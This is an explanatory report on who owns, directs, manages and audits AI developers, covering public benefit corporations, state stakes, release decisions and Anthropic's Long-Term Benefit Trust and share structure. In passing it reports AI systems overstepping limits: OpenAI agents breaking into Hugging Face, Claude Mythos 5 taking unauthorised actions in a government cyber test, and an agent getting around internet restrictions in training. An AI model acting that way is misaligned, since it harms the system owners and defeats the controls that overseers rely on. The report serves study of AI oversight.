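# State ownership and trusteeship of AI developers: who directs and audits safety-critical decisions

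## Owning, directing, managing and auditing an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. State ownership and trusteeship both give someone other than its private investors power over the company. Under state ownership, a government holds some or all of the company's shares. Under trusteeship, a person or body holds power over the company for a stated purpose and not for the trustee's own gain. In both cases, professional managers usually still run the business day to day.

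Public debate tends to group owning, directing, managing and auditing an AI developer under "nationalization", a word that suggests a single event, the seizure of a company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the far end of a long range of controls that begins with reporting duties, and the real dispute as one over decision rights, meaning who may decide whether a model is released, delayed, or offered only to selected customers. Ownership alone does not settle who decides, because under the ordinary rules of company governance a government can own a large part of a company without having any say over a release, and a body with no claim on the profits can make the final decision.

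### How a company is ordinarily governed

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised 2023) describes a division of labour common to most countries with stock markets. Shareholders provide money, and in return they elect and remove board members, share in the profits, approve the external auditor and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as amending the company's charter or selling the business. They do not manage the company, since investors with different goals and time horizons could hardly run it by voting on every decision. The board sets strategy, decides how much risk the company will accept, and appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and the other officers manage everything else.

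Delaware, where most large American companies register, has written much the same division into law. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can leave nearly all decisions to officers as long as the board still directs them. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director with or without cause, though they need a cause if directors serve staggered terms, unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders who dislike a decision can therefore replace the directors responsible, but they usually cannot vote on the decision itself. The state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that some major transactions need shareholders' consent, but that business decisions generally belong to the board. Company law treats releasing an AI model as a business decision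 like any other, whatever the model can do.

Most directors serve part-time and rely on officers for information. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. This protection is reasonable because a board cannot rerun every test, but it also means that directors can make a serious mistake without being liable for it.

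Auditors exist partly to narrow that gap. The external auditor examines the accounts. Internal auditors work inside the company, and the OECD considers it good practice for them to report to an independent committee of the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that companies building the most advanced models should also have internal auditors, organisationally separate from senior management. They could identify ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of current risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. Because Schuett is extending a general corporate governance practice to AI developers, his argument shows what internal audit could do there but not how well it would work.

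### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, according to the case law summarised in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. An AI developer could name the safe development of AI as that benefit.

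In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled on what this duty requires. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a financing deal that let two of its lenders raise their holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, claiming that the directors had failed to pursue the highest price reasonably available, as directors of an ordinary company must when they hand over control. The court dismissed the claim, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty because pursuing price alone would contradict the balancing that the statute demands. Greco and Guarnera explain that the statute protects a balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

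Directors who postpone a lucrative release for the public's sake are hard to sue, but so are directors who weigh the same interests and release at once. Members of the public cannot sue, because under the Delaware Code directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing, which at an unlisted developer worth $500 billion means owning $10 billion of stock. At a listed company, the threshold is $2 million of shares if that is less than 2%. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The legal form therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require it, so a great deal depends on who chooses the directors.

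### Control rights and cash-flow rights

An ordinary share carries both control rights, the power to vote on or veto a company's decisions, and cash-flow rights, the right to part of its profits. The Delaware Code allows a company to separate the two. The company's charter can give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and can give some directors more votes than others. The OECD notes that companies also issue shares with limited or no voting rights.

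A company can give profits and control to different shareholders. Suppose an invented company has 101 shares and five directors. Investors hold 90 shares, which carry profits and elect two directors. A public fund holds 10 shares, which carry profits but no votes. A trust holds the last share, which earns nothing but elects three directors. If the company pays out $100 million, the investors get $90 million, the fund gets $10 million and the trust gets nothing. If the board then votes on delaying a product, the trust's three directors can outvote the investors' two, and the fund has no say. The investors cannot remove the trust's directors without cause, because in Delaware only the class of shares that elected a director can do that.

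In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) recommends that governments take a position close to the fund's. He would keep any state stake in a separate public fund with its votes capped or suspended, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has reasons to go easy on the company. The public would share in the financial returns, and safety rules would have to come from independent regulators and courts.

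The trust's position carries a different risk, because a trustee with no money at stake loses none when a decision goes badly. The OECD warns of abuse where controlling shareholders hold power out of proportion to the financial risk they bear, though it is mainly concerned with self-dealing, which should tempt a trustee less if the trust cannot take profits.

Some control rights only let their holder block decisions. A golden share, for example, is a special share that lets a government veto listed decisions without owning much of the company. The government can use it to stop a merger, if mergers are on the list, but not to order a safety test.

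### Directing, managing and auditing

Directing a company means setting its aims and the limits it must stay within. Managing it means running its daily operations within those limits. Auditing it means checking, independently of the managers, whether they have kept to the limits and whether their reports are accurate.

Before a model release, whoever directs the developer might require that no model able to break into well-defended computer systems be sold without certain safeguards. Managers then run the tests, build the safeguards and propose a release date. An auditor checks whether those tests could have detected the danger. Under this division, the company's own safety team is part of management, however independent-minded its members are, because it answers to the same chief executive as the people selling the product. An auditor normally has no power to stop a release, so an audit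 matters only if its findings reach someone with that power.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the risk policies that developers publish, shows that even within the management role, a developer can cover some parts well and omit others. Its criteria include a named owner for every key risk, a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, and a defined procedure for go/no-go decisions. One company scored 90% for its committee of four senior staff and 75% for its go/no-go procedure, but zero on risk owners, whom its policy did not mention.

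### The safety-critical decisions

A safety-critical decision is a decision to start, continue, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw an AI model when a mistake could cause severe public harm. General company law does not assign these decisions to a particular level of the company, so each developer works out its own procedure. OpenAI has published an unusually explicit one in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Company leaders appoint the advisory group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group.

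These rules are changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. It still includes the advisory group and the board committee.

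The table combines these procedures with the general division of labour between boards and officers. Other developers may draw the lines differently.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Scale, cost and precautions | Research managers and the chief executive; the board mostly sees a large item of spending |
| Continue training | Whether dangerous abilities call for more safeguards or a pause | Research managers, with advice from safety staff |
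| Use internally | Whether employees may put the model to work | Senior managers, after a safety review |
| Release | Who gets the model, when, and with what safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Restrict | Whether to limit access to trusted users or remove features | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Withdraw | Whether to take the model out of use after harm or new evidence | The chief executive, with urgent advice from safety staff |

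Half of these decisions come before release, so an overseer who first hears about a model near its launch date has missed three chances to intervene. A model can do damage at any of those earlier points. OpenAI restructured its research systems after an incident in July 2026 that, OpenAI writes, showed it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means sealing a model off from outside systems.

### Six arrangements

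Six kinds of arrangement could give someone other than the investors and managers a say in these decisions, and they can overlap.

- Private trustees with no financial stake choose some or all of the company's directors.
- A controlling charity holds the decisive votes and must use them for its charitable purpose.
- A minority state stake gives a government part of the profits and perhaps some votes, while a golden share gives it a veto over listed decisions.
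- Half or full state ownership gives a government at least half of the shares and, usually, a leading part in choosing the board.
- Government direction of private operators leaves private managers running the company or laboratory while a public agency gives the orders.
- Regulation without ownership leaves the shares and the board alone and binds the company through law.

### The test case

A hypothetical release decision can be used to compare owning, directing, managing and auditing. A developer has finished training a model. Its tests have not shown that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, but they cannot rule it out. Managers want to release the model on schedule, while safety staff ask for a two-month delay.

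Results like this are to be expected because a single round of tests shows the least a model can do, and users may later draw more out of it with better tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold simply because it could not rule this out. In 2026, OpenAI went further with its model Astra. It first judged that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, then concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it did.

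Four questions apply to the test case under every arrangement:

1. Who must be told that the tests were inconclusive and that safety staff want a delay?
2. Who decides whether to release?
3. Who can overrule that person?
4. Who checks afterwards whether the decision was sound and the information behind it accurate?

Timing matters most for the third. If nobody acts, the model is released on schedule, and after that a power to overrule can only be used to restrict or withdraw it. Schuett lists among the difficulties of governing advanced AI that a developer can hardly prevent a deployed model from causing harm, and that such models can spread quickly.

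Suppose, ignoring regulators for now, that the developer is an investor-owned company with procedures like OpenAI's of 2025. The advisory group and the chief executive hear of the dispute. The board's safety committee also hears of it if the company follows the practice in OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, where company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, but that briefing comes from one side of the dispute. The chief executive decides, and the board can overrule the decision if it learns enough before the launch date. Shareholders can only replace the board, which is unlikely to happen within the two months. Afterwards the external auditor checks the accounts. Whether anyone independent checks the cyber tests depends on whether the company has chosen to appoint an internal auditor and included model safety in that auditor's remit.

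## Where a developer's private interests part from the public's

In the test case, an honest and careful chief executive acting for the company's owners can still decide against the public's interest, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures. A developer worth $1 trillion can release a model now or wait two months. Releasing now earns the company an extra $20 billion and gives users $30 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. It also creates a 1% chance of an accident that the delay would prevent, and that accident would cost people outside the company $20 trillion.

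For the public as a whole, early release brings $50 billion in gains and an expected loss of about $200 billion (a 1% chance of losing $20 trillion), so the company should wait. The owners, however, favour release because they stand to gain $20 billion and their expected loss is at most $10 billion (a 1% chance of losing the company's full $1 trillion value).

The sums differ partly because the harm falls on outsiders. A hospital whose computers stop working may never have bought anything from the developer, so the developer can't lose it as a customer. Tort law exists partly to make those who cause such harm through carelessness pay for it. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would count the full $200 billion and wait.

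Limited liability prevents that. People injured by a company can claim its assets but not its shareholders' other wealth, so at least $19 trillion of the damage falls on the victims or on taxpayers who help them. Even $1 trillion overstates what victims could collect, because a developer's market value largely reflects expected profits, which an accident might wipe out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a market value of around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to the CNN report in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to its share prospectus, as cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi.

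Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes any weakening of tort liability but says liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees on both points.

In the example, the company would release at any accident risk below 2%, while the public would accept only a risk below 0.25%. If a test would move the 1% estimate to either 0.1% or 1.5%, the company would release after either result, so it has no financial reason to pay for the test. The public would want the release only if the estimate fell to 0.1%.

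Competition widens the gap. Suppose that waiting would also let a rival take customers worth $60 billion to the company. The company now gains $80 billion by releasing early, and will do so at any risk below 8%. Most of that $60 billion moves to the rival, so the public does not lose it. But if the rival's model is just as dangerous, waiting alone improves public safety by less than the example suggests. This is a developer's best argument for not waiting alone, but the rival can make it too, so both may release early even if both would rather have waited together.

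In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. A personal blog post, *We Should Slow Down* (2026), adds that the two leading companies are also under pressure to pay off debts and justify their valuations. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. A company has to pay such bills even if it has no new model to sell.

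If the state owned half the shares and voted only for the highest return, its share of the gain would be $10 billion and its share of the expected loss at most $5 billion, so it would still favour release. A larger stake would raise both figures in proportion and would not change its vote.

| Who votes, and for what | Gain counted | Expected loss counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners, for returns | $20 billion | At most $10 billion | Release |
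| State with half the shares, for returns | $10 billion | At most $5 billion | Release |
| State with all the shares, for returns | $20 billion | At most $10 billion | Release |
| Trustee with no shares, for the public | $50 billion | About $200 billion | Wait |

An owner's voting mandate therefore matters more than the size of its stake. A real government would bear some of the damage through lost taxes and emergency spending, but officials who vote its shares only for returns have to ignore that. (It may also have reasons of its own to want the model early, such as military use.)

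The conflict depends on the size of the possible accident. If the harm were $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion, the public's expected loss would be $20 billion, and everyone in the table would favour release. Nobody can measure the probability or the damage this precisely in a real case, so managers who want to release can sincerely believe the lower estimate.

### What a contract cannot specify

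A government that distrusts the company's calculations could write the necessary precautions into a contract. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model why this may fail. They consider a service, such as a prison, that a government can either run with its own employees or buy from a private contractor. Any contract for the service is incomplete, meaning that the parties cannot foresee and settle every situation in advance. In their account, ownership adds the right to approve changes that the contract does not mention.

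The manager of the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society, *B*, and the manager's running cost, *C*, are then:

*B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)

*C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*)

*B*₀ and *C*₀ describe the basic service in the contract. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*). Effort on quality adds *β*(*i*), after subtracting what the improvement costs to provide. Both sides can observe these changes, but neither could prove them in court, so a contract cannot reward or forbid them. Counting the effort itself as a cost, society does best when the manager maximises:

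*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. For a quality improvement, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises:

*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

The contractor's payoff does not include the lost quality, *b*(*e*). The contractor therefore keeps cutting until *c*′(*e*) = 1, when another dollar of effort saves only a dollar. The best stopping point for society comes earlier, at *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1, because each cut also lowers quality.

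A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, and the government does care about quality. But the government can also replace the manager and keep some of the benefit of the manager's ideas. The symbol *λ* stands for the fraction that it cannot get without the manager, from 0 to 1, and the two sides split that fraction equally. The public manager maximises:

(*λ*/2)[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

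The public manager takes into account the quality lost by cutting costs, but gets at most half the gain from any idea, and so puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. The private contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, though it improves it at least as much as the public manager does.

The comparison can be close. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *c*(*e*) = 4√*e*, *b*(*e*) = *e* and *β*(*i*) = 4√*i*, all in millions of dollars.

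| | Effort on cutting costs | Costs saved | Quality lost | Effort on quality | Quality gained | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| Private contractor | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Public manager, *λ* = 1 | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Public manager, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.03 |

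An irreplaceable public manager does much better than the contractor here. At *λ* = 0.5 the two do almost equally well, and at *λ* = 0.25 the public manager's net gain falls to 1.73, well below the contractor's.

Hart and colleagues find private operation better when cutting costs does little damage to quality, or when there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives. Public operation is better when the loss of quality from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings, as long as new ideas for improving quality matter little or public employees have almost as much reason to produce them. They favour private firms for collecting garbage and for making weapons, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation in weapons matters a great deal. They favour public operation for maximum-security prisons, where it is hard to write down when a guard may use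 force.

They admit that their evidence on prisons is thin. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. The contract for a private detention centre in New Jersey specified the types of workers to hire, but it still allowed the operator to employ guards whose previous job had been guarding goods in warehouses. The operator also told its guards not to share information with government officials who worked on the premises. A riot broke out at the centre in 1995. The immigration service, which had hired the operator, had not enforced even the terms that were in the contract.

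Safety testing resembles prisons in that a contract cannot rule out every harmful shortcut. A government can require a developer to run a named set of cyber tests and report the scores, but it can hardly specify how hard testers must try to draw a dangerous ability out of the model, or which odd results deserve another week. A developer in a hurry can meet every written requirement and still skip an experiment that nobody thought to list. Safety testing also resembles weapons in that it needs innovation. Testers need new methods as AI models change, and under Hart and colleagues' economic model, private developers may have stronger reasons to invent them. Hart and colleagues find the same combination in schools, where cutting costs may do serious damage and innovation is probably important, and their propositions give no clear answer in that case.

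The case for private ownership is weaker for AI developers than for the contractors in Hart and colleagues' model, which assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. In the release example, the two months saved are worth $50 billion to the company and its users, but the expected damage is $200 billion. If every available cut were like that, it would be best to make none. A public manager who had to bargain over the net gain would make no cuts, while a private manager would still make them.

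In the model, the government also pays for better quality. A developer's customers can judge whether an AI model writes good code, but they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Competition for their business therefore gives developers less reason to improve safety than it would if those customers bore the danger themselves.

The public manager's restraint also depends on what the approving official takes into account. An official who considered only returns would ignore *b*(*e*), just as the contractor does. Hart and colleagues therefore start by assuming a public-spirited government, then show that bribery would lead to too much privatisation, while political patronage would lead to too little.

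Amodei (2026) disagrees with the idea that nobody pays for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talent and rivals copy them. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, developers have more reason to improve safety than the model implies, at least where recruits and customers can see the improvement.

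### The record at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither developer has behaved exactly like the profit-maximising company in the example. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Bloomberg's account in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision painful, but it delayed the release by about a week, and nobody knows how long he would have waited if the result had stayed unclear.

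The pauses of summer 2026 were longer. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return.

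It is hard to estimate what these pauses cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz calls poor growth by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to unpopular models and strong competition, and the pause may have contributed little. The pauses show that a developer can stop profitable work for weeks and survive. But they came after break-ins or other misbehaviour, when the prospect of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers also gave the companies a selfish reason to be careful.

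OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with testing and use that involved tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns among its researchers, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is the nearest real parallel to the test case, because the model was finished, its release was planned and people inside the company had doubts. The doubters prevailed, and OpenAI gave up at least some months of sales. It probably also lost ground to Anthropic. After Anthropic's October filing, Mowshowitz judged that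 Anthropic clearly had the best model on offer and would keep that position at least until OpenAI's next models arrived.

Developers' promises about future restraint have been less reliable, at least at Anthropic. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for level four. The policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had originally promised.

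Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is the same as in the worked example, where waiting alone hurts the company more and protects the public less once a rival is close behind. Defenders of the new policy argue that voluntary practices can shape later regulation even if they aren't absolute. Critics reply that a company that judges its own safety arguments can always find one that convinces it. Anthropic lost some trust but avoided a possible pause, and the change shows how easily a company can rewrite a promise that no outsider can enforce.

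Anthropic described the same pressure to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, filed on 26 October. The cover sets out the company's duties as a public benefit corporation and the unusual share classes meant to support them. The risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages. In it, the company warns that AI that helps build its own successors could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News. Flaws might also pass from one model to the next in ways that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

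Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, so the warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic's business plan makes it more striking. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the core of the plan is using AI to develop better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also finds that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

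Five weeks later, Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow longer if safety progress by January did not satisfy the company. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press account in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety work, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

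The company's shares rose 15.9% that day. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that markets do not always penalise restraint. The announcement is also the clearest case in this record of a developer slowing down before something went wrong.

The delay may still be small relative to the problem. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had recently estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. At that pace, stopping all work for six weeks would give up as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks would have a year earlier, and Anthropic was stopping only part of its work.

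Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself without human help, the waiting periods would total twelve weeks.

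Amodei calls the steps voluntary and unilateral, and rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz quotes in his commentary on the essay.

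## Trustees who appoint the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect and remove most of the company's directors. Anthropic had this partial answer to the problem of self-regulation years before Amodei wrote that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021, and the company announced the trust in 2023.

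### The case for trustees

In that announcement, Anthropic started from the conflict in the worked example above, where most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can partly protect themselves by bargaining over prices and terms, but the general public cannot. Directors answer to stockholders alone, and companies often pay them partly in shares, which pushes them further towards stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic argued that ordinary governance serves the public less well as harm to outsiders grows, and that AI might cause more such harm than any earlier technology.

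Anthropic thought that becoming a public benefit corporation solved only part of the problem, because nobody could dismiss directors on the public's behalf for ignoring its interests. It intended the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", with the usual power over directors but no claim on the profits. In the worked example, the only voter who chose to wait also had no claim on the profits.

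Anthropic expected trustees to intervene in rare, extreme cases, not in everyday business, where it thinks safety and commercial success mostly go together. Trustees could make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by foreign governments, even when rushing to market would be more profitable.

A defender of trustees can also claim two advantages over state ownership. Trustees don't have to win elections or equip an army, so they have fewer reasons of their own to want a model early. The company can also keep raising private money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reported that the company's share sale, at an offer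 price of $83, brought it about $91.6 billion more before costs when trading began on 19 November.

Investors paid this even though Anthropic had warned them that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, a warning quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trustees have not deterred investors, but that may be because investors expect the trustees never to cost them much.

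### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it to achieve a stated purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances that purpose against the interests of its stockholders and of the people its conduct affects.

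The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. The share pays nothing, the trustees cannot sell it, and it carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Under the 2023 plan, the trust would start with one of five directors, then get a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic chose this gradual approach because it wanted time to correct an untested design and thought a young company often works best when few people have to agree.

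Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which keeps investors and managers out of the choice. It also means no outsider can vote the trustees out if they grow too close to the company.

The first group consisted of:

- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity
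- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity group

Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and for a while the remaining trustees did not replace them. By late October 2026, the trustees included Shah as chair, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs had just joined, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

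Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These four trustees made their careers in global health, economics, national security and physics, which supports his view. Careers outside AI safety may matter less for picking directors, which mostly takes good judgement of people, than for deciding whether an inconclusive cyber test is cause for concern.

At the time of the October filing, Anthropic's directors included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who chairs the board. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings was the lead independent director. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust had appointed Hastings and Narasimhan.

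Unlike the trustees, the directors can have a financial stake in Anthropic. Hastings held 9,410 stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, and Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth. These sums may not sway rich men, but directors can still profit from a release they vote on.

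The trustees choose directors and advise the company. They don't set strategy, run operations or approve releases. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; only the board can do that.

Investors worried about this in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and had to take him back five days later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not happen at Anthropic. The trust's basic design allows it, because the Class T directors form a majority of the board. But since the listing, the trustees have needed the founders' cooperation to fill the last seat in that majority.

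### Votes after the listing

Anthropic divided control and profit among five classes of shares in its prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |
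| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who buys a partner's shares can usually vote them. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which will hold Class N shares so that it does not vote.

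Class F is a single share whose voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% as the company issues Class A shares. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Some decisions need more than four, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot reach a majority, for example because one has left and the other six are evenly split, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which would leave the decision to ordinary investors.

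The founders also hold Class A shares. After the listing, each had about 3.2% of that class, which gave each about 1.6% of all general votes. When all seven agree, these shares bring their total to roughly 61% of the votes.

Anthropic defends this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An investor who thinks the company is too cautious cannot buy enough shares to outvote the founders, so Class F protects the mission from stock market pressure without relying on the trust.

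Unlike the trustees, though, the founders have a financial interest in the company. Each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion from these shares. Even a founder who cares only about the charities has a reason to want a high share price, because the charities then get more.

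The founders can also influence the trust's majority. The board has seven seats, according to the Associated Press account in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust elects three directors on its own, and the shareholders elect another three, which in practice lets the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Under the 2023 plan, the trust would eventually have elected a majority by itself, three of five directors, rather than the three of seven it elects in the listed company.

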